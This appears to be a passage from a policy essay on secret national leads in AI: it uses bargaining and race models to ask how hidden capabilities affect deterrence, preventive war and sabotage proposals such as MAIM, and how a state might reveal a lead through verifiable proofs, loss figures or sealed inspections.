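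*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, has a formula that shows how much this matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable a prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the initial cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 10, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize of at least 100. At a 90% chance, a prize of about 2.2 is enough. B could not see that the danger had grown if the improvement came from an AI system it did not know about.

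A more basic objection to using a bargaining model here comes from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which argues that the rewards of winning a race for a powerful technology may be so large and sudden that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as a prize to divide. That seems right for superintelligence itself. The model is more useful for an ordinary dispute, such as one over an island, that happens while one side has a hidden lead.

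### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists think stability depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other, so even the prospect of such a defence would alarm them.

Others doubt that advanced AI would let a state disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Delaney notes that states can protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. Tiny drones that blocked missile launchers would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads. If a state had 600 warheads and an attack disabled 95% of them, 30 would remain, enough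 to destroy many cities.

The best argument that an unseen lead could undermine deterrence is that, if AI greatly accelerated weapons research, a state might see a threat to its deterrent years before it could respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. But the attacker would also have to build and test its new weapons, and it could not rehearse against the real arsenal.

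The sceptics have the stronger case if the lead is the size Amodei describes. A disarming strike would have to succeed almost perfectly at the first attempt, and 6 to 12 months is a short time in which to turn better software into a weapon capable of that. But nobody has good evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike could still be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

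### Miscalculation in a crisis over something else

An unseen AI lead could matter most in a dispute about something other than AI. Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. If China believed the two sides were evenly matched, it might demand more than an American government with a hidden advantage would concede.

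China probably has more than a slight suspicion of an unseen American lead, since its officials know that American companies have unreleased models. But they also have to judge whether those models would change the result of a war. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could surprise China even though it had watched the data centres being built.

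Cyberweapons are the advantage from an AI lead that most resembles a clandestine capability. A model might find flaws in a rival's military networks that the rival could fix within days of learning about them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

The state with the lead can miscalculate too. Suppose A's engineers have convinced its leaders that AI gives them a 0.95 chance of winning, but the true figure, which B has estimated correctly, is 0.6. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed stake by fighting, A will insist on at least 0.85 of the stake and B will concede at most 0.7. Because B's estimate is already correct, A could show B everything it had without bringing the two sides any closer. A realistic test would help more because it might correct A's mistake.

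### No deterrence from a lead that nobody sees

A hidden AI lead deters an attack no better than any other hidden weapon. In the earlier example, where A held three quarters of the prize, B attacked if it thought its chance of winning was above 0.35. If B does not know about A's AI lead, it estimates that chance at 0.5 and attacks, although the true figure is 0.05.

Because the lead is so large, a moderate suspicion of it would deter B. B would hold back if it thought the lead was more than one third likely, whereas the smaller secret weapon in the earlier example deterred B only if B thought the weapon was more than one half likely to exist. A state with an AI lead may therefore get some deterrence from rumours and from its companies' reputation.

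If B's losses from war were 0.5, B would attack only if it had more than a 75% chance of winning. It would not attack even if it thought A had no AI lead. A hidden lead would therefore often add little to the deterrence that already exists between nuclear powers. It could add more in a limited conflict, such as a blockade, if leaders believed they could keep the fighting from becoming nuclear.

### Preventive attack once a rival suspects the lead

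A rival that suspects a growing lead may decide to act before it is too late. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. If China can spy on the project, it can steal the research and keep up, but otherwise it may fall so far behind that it uses force.

They see only three ways for such a project to avoid a serious risk of war. China might fail to understand what superintelligence means, the United States might hide how close it was to building it, or China might expect to win the race itself. They argue that if China didn't understand, the United States would lose its usual reason for racing, and they consider secrecy unlikely to work. The third would require a very close race, which would leave little time for safety.

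They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of an AI race do, in order to argue against the race on its supporters' own terms. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly went to war. This shows that players find the reasoning natural, but real leaders may be more reluctant to go to war because they would have to live with the consequences of a nuclear one.

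Under Powell's condition for preventive war, a patient B whose chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 would attack only if war destroyed less than about 31% of what was at stake. A nuclear war over an ordinary dispute would destroy more than that, so the condition rules it out. But Patell and Guest point out that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid something it considered just as bad.

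Sabotage would be a less drastic choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM rivals threaten to stop the project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards.

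Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see the activity they are supposed to stop. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes that states treat fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human help, as a reason for sabotage. This research would happen inside a company's computers. A rival that could not observe it might attack because of something more visible, such as an unusually large data centre, and hit an ordinary commercial project.

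David Abecassis argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point about sudden, unobserved progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have them, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but it concedes that an unseen lead is dangerous either way.

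Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gave up its programme would lose about as much as one whose programme was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection.

Protecting AI projects from sabotage and theft could itself raise the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security could also hide more of a lead. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the very highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can see something of a project are less likely to bomb it. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to make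 it harder to steal. This may be wise for other reasons, but it could leave foreign governments with less information.

Delaney, unusually, puts numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that it would use sabotage or attack to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence.

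The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks American AI projects and the United States does not back down. War is most likely in this outcome, but the 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war, since the attacks could be limited to computer networks. The percentages are one researcher's judgement. He treats the three steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

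Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be able to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Such a lead is less provoking while it stays hidden.

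A rival's partial uncertainty may also make war less likely. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would find it very hard to reassure a rival that was certain of imminent American dominance, because a promise made now might mean little once nobody could enforce it. But a real rival would probably doubt that dominance was possible, that the United States was about to achieve it, or that it would use it to destroy other states. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack.

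Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that, if it is possible, the United States is about to achieve it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then destroy its rivals. The rival would put its chance of destruction at 12.5%. Proof that the United States was about to achieve dominance would settle the first two questions and raise that estimate to 50%, even if American intentions had not changed.

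### When rivals learn how far apart they are

Secrecy also affects how carefully states develop AI. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each decides how much of its research ability to devote to safety, which slows its progress. The winner then uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, a disaster may harm both states. The risk in this model is a technological accident, such as losing control of an AI system, rather than war.

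Revealing each side's ability can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the two turn out to be far apart, the leader can be careful and the other has little to gain by rushing, but if they turn out to be close, both neglect safety. When even the smallest advantage decides the race, the leader's safety level, from 0 to 1, is its lead in ability divided by the enmity between the states (how much a state minds its rival winning). At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.3 reduces safety to one third, which means a 67% chance of disaster.

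On average, open information is safer than secrecy unless small advantages are very likely to decide the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once a performance lead of 0.5 gives about a 95% chance of winning. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he made it a priority once he saw how far the Soviets had got.

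It is hard to say whether a lead in AI would be decisive. A lead of 6 to 12 months might matter little if progress were steady, because the state behind would soon have the same abilities. If automated research let a small lead grow quickly, the same lead could be decisive, and proof that the two countries were close would encourage both to take risks.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that the choice between racing and pausing depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, and the risk of catastrophe. In some conditions, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other would race. If one state has a hidden lead, the two governments may disagree about which conditions apply, and one may suspect that a pause the other considers fair is a trap.

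In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, the weaker state can only compete less when it learns that it is far behind. A real nuclear-armed state in that position could also attack, so revealing a wide gap might reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of war.

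## How a state could show an AI lead without giving it away

A state with a secret AI lead could reveal some parts of it far more safely than others. The risk of revealing each part depends on Green and Long's two variables: how unique the capability is and how easily the rival could respond to it.

### What disclosure would do to each part of the lead

| Part of the lead | Could the owner replace it? | Rival's likely response | Effect of disclosure |
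|---|---|---|---|
| General model ability | Partly | Work harder on its own models | Costs little at once, but may speed up the rival |
| Newly found software flaws | Yes, if the model can find more | Repair them within days | Destroys every flaw revealed |
| Military planning tools | Uncertain | Change its own plans | Costs little if only the tool's existence comes out, a lot if its plans do |
| Training methods | No | Copy them | Gives away much of the lead |

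A model's general ability is the safest part of a lead to show, because a rival can't cancel out that advantage by patching its own software. Training methods are the most dangerous part to reveal. The Soviet Union needed about 20 years to match American submarines, but a new training method may fit in a few pages, and a rival that already has the chips and engineers could start using it at once.

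The ability to find software flaws matters more than any particular flaw. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced that an automated system had found 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and written repairs for them. Each would have let someone with limited access to a computer take control of it. A state could similarly give up one batch of flaws to signal that it could find hundreds more, though the repairs would also make its rival's computers safer.

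A planning tool, like the American "left hook" of 1991, is less useful if the enemy knows what to expect. An enemy learns little from hearing that the tool exists, but if it could run the tool, it might see which attacks the tool tends to recommend and guard against them. The owner could instead demonstrate the tool on an invented war, though that would prove less about how well it plans real ones.

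### Results that anyone can check

A state could credibly show an AI lead by publishing the answer to a problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check. A state with weaker AI would have no answer to publish, and the answer need not help a rival find a countermeasure.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n in the worst case. A foreign government's mathematicians could check the refutation without trusting OpenAI or seeing the model. In the announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its new manuscripts "a form of raw research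 data" and asked outside experts to organise the study of them.

Claims that nobody can check are much less convincing. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the website Live in the Future, the person who maintains a database of these problems soon showed that the model had only found solutions that were already published, and the executive deleted the post.

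A proof that others can check is only limited evidence of an AI model's capability. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI later published a version of the proof that anyone can check by machine, which, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, removes the need to trust the company about the mathematics. But the check can't show how capable the model is, how much it relied on other people's work (the subject of the controversy) or how many other problems it failed to solve.

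Announcements can also leak information about resources. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, about 10,000 AI agents working at once took 88 hours to reach the Navier–Stokes result, at a cost of millions of dollars. A rival can use such figures to estimate what a similar attempt would cost.

Anthropic's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how easily a state could misjudge whether its lead is unique. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared on 27 October, a day after OpenAI's announcement, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, so Anthropic had kept a major result private for ten days when OpenAI made its announcement. Anyone who concluded on 26 October that only OpenAI could do this was wrong. Both companies are American,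 so this is no evidence that a Chinese laboratory could have done the same. But it should make any government less sure that it alone has an ability, and a state loses less by revealing something its rival can already do.

Publishing a result also gives it away. Publishing the 3-SAT result did no military harm, but if a model had found a way to break a rival's ciphers, publishing the method would have made it useless. The safest results to publish are therefore those with no military use, but they are also poor evidence of how well a state would fight.

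### Publishing the pace of progress

A developer can reveal how fast its models are improving without explaining why. For example, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

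Pachocki admitted that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. A competitor can see from the figures that the models improved, but not whether the cause was more computing power, better data or a new technique.

A foreign government would find the record hard to check, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code. The record would also be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a rival that watched only pretraining loss would have missed it.

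Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among downloadable models with the same loss, ability still rose over time, about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models. Companies' loss figures are also not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their loss per piece. Pachocki expects a further fall in loss to bring "transformative capabilities" but writes that he does not know what they will be, and a foreign general is unlikely to predict them any better.

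### Demonstrations and outside tests

A state that arranges its own demonstration could try many times in private and show only a success. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and choose which results to reveal. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing among the results, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only one.

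Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong. If A is strong, its model would solve a test problem 80% of the time, and if A is weak, 20% of the time. If A announces a single attempt and succeeds, B's estimate that A is strong rises to 63%, just above the 60% at which B made a safe offer in the first bargaining example. But if A could have made ten secret attempts, even a weak A would have had an 89% chance of at least one success. B's estimate then rises only to 32%, and B still makes the low offer.

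The rival could prevent this by setting the problems itself. For example, its scientists could bring new problems in a sealed envelope and time the model as it worked. They would see the model's answers and speed without learning how it was trained. They would also need to know that no human experts were secretly helping.

An outside evaluator could run such tests over a longer period. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess the alignment and safeguards of the company's models. The rules include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and a waiting period before publication. These organisations were not measuring military strength, and China would have little reason to trust evaluators that an American company had admitted. A neutral team might be more credible, but its members would all be targets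 for spies.

Domestic oversight doesn't solve this problem, because a foreign government can't inspect audits it isn't allowed to see. For example, six American companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Private briefings and general release

A private briefing lets a government show its rival more than it would publish, and spares the rival a public humiliation like the one Khrushchev suffered after the Gilpatric speech. Officials could combine it with a test set by the rival, which would otherwise have only their word for what they claimed. A briefing also requires a working relationship. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with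 Xi Jinping. That doesn't rule out a briefing about capabilities, but it makes one harder to arrange.

General release is the most convincing way to prove what a model can do, because the rival can test it on any problem it likes, though it proves nothing about unreleased models. Release also exposes the model to distillation, in which a competitor asks it huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The competitor can copy some of the model's abilities this way without seeing its internal workings. The owner can limit distillation by restricting access, but this also makes the model harder to test.

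### Why none of this proves military strength

A theorem proved by a state's AI would tell a rival nothing about the state's weapons, its crews or its access to the rival's networks. A low pretraining loss is even less directly related to military capability. Even if a test measured the model perfectly, the rival would still have to guess how much the model would change a war.

In the earlier example of a near-decisive lead, B had to be about 69% sure of the lead before making an offer that a strong A would accept. If a published proof convinces B that A's models are far ahead, but B thinks there is only a 40% chance that they would be nearly decisive in war, B still makes the low offer.

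The same proof might still deter an attack. In the deterrence example, B held back once it thought such a lead was more than one third likely. Civilian demonstrations may therefore discourage a rival from starting a war long before they persuade it to make concessions.

A state could prove more with a military exercise, for instance by letting a rival watch AI-controlled drones defeat a skilled opponent. But the rival could then prepare for the tactics it saw. Japan hid its strength before 1904 to avoid the same problem.

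### Sharing secrets under enforceable rules

States might share more if they could stop rivals from misusing the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) begins with a war between two states, A and B, that ordinary inspection can't prevent. B makes an offer without knowing whether A's army is strong. A also has a weak point in one of two places, and B doesn't know which. B would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't guess. Inspectors assessing A's army would also find the weak point, so A refuses inspection even when its army is strong. In that case, the two fight if B thought a strong army was unlikely enough.

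DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side hand its decisions to a device that can read the other side's device. A's device reveals A's secrets only if B's device is bound to respect the agreed deal and not to attack the weak point. Otherwise, A's device reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it could expect to be under punishment, including peaceful deals that no ordinary negotiation could guarantee.

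The first bargaining example shows why this is such a large change. When B thought A was only 5% likely to be strong, no ordinary procedure could guarantee peace, because a weak A could claim the 0.7 that a strong A needed. If the devices revealed A's strength, the deal could give a strong A 0.75 and a weak A 0.45. Either type of A would then expect more from the deal than from war, and B would average 0.535, compared with the 0.385 it could expect from fighting.

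Two devices that each wait for the other to decide could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that simulate each other but have a small chance, ε, of cooperating without checking. The programs share a random signal, so they skip the check at the same time. A player who cheats can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, the limit is about 2% of that payoff.

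The scheme assumes that nobody can disclose false information, that commitments are binding and that each side can verify the program that controls the other's behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no human institution or AI system has these abilities today. They suggest building a secure box in which copies of two AI agents could read each other's code. The copies would report only what their devices had decided, and would lose everything if either tried to leak a secret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

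The hardest part for states is making the commitment binding. A program can output a promise not to attack, but the government still controls its army. To make the promise binding, the government would have to give the program control of its forces, which no great power is likely to do.

Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose in *Conditional Recall* that the inspector should forget what it saw. They imagine two countries that each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate a settlement based on what they have seen, then take a pill that erases the memory, so neither can use the other's secrets in a later attack. People can't erase their memories this way, but an AI agent might be able to. It would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware could prove to both sides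 which program was running and delete the secrets afterwards. A "one-time program", which can run only once, would stop either side from repeating the inspection.

Parts of this technology exist, but Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from sealed processors by studying their timing and patterns of memory use. Great powers would be unusually capable attackers, and one of the two would have the machine in its own building. Most of the systems Schlegel and Sun list come from American companies such as Intel and NVIDIA, so China would have to trust its rival's chips. The two sides would need hardware that both could inspect and neither could secretly alter. They would also need reliable sensors, because the sealed agent could not otherwise tell a real missile from a convincing model.

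Forgetting would not keep everything secret, because the settlement reveals information. If B's agent recommends giving A 0.75 of the prize after the inspection, B's government can infer that A is strong. It doesn't know why, so it can't design a precise countermeasure, but it can arm more heavily or look for allies.

AI models are better suited than submarines or missiles to inspections that show a capability without giving it away, because they are software. One state could load its model into a sealed machine, its rival could supply secret test problems, and the machine could release only the scores. The scores would measure the model's ability on those problems, but not its value in war.

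### The case against disclosure

Disclosure can speed up a race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that discover they are close in the race neglect safety, and the two refutations of October 2026 were evidence that two companies were close. A rival that learns it is far behind may also hurry if it believes it can catch up.

The danger of a preventive attack depends on what the state reveals. A solved problem shows what its models can do now. A record of falling loss also suggests how much they will improve, and a rival that sees progress become seven times faster may conclude that it has little time left to act. In a dispute over Taiwan, for example, a state that wants to correct its rival's view of the current balance would do better to demonstrate something its models can already do than to publish a trend.

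The rival may also think the display was staged. It will remember that the United States seems to have fed the Soviet Union false information about stealth aircraft, and it may suspect that human experts secretly helped or that hundreds of failures went unreported. Machine-checked results and problems set by the rival can reduce some of this suspicion, but they won't help if the rival believes an AI lead doesn't matter in war.

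A rival that overestimates the lead is harder to correct, because a demonstration shows only the minimum that a state can do. If China wrongly believed that the United States was months from superintelligence, no theorem or test score could prove that the United States wasn't running a stronger model in another building. Iraq had a similar problem in 2003, when it could not easily prove that it had no hidden weapons. To reassure China, the United States would have to let it monitor whole data centres, which would reveal far more than a test of one model and might show an attacker what to bomb.
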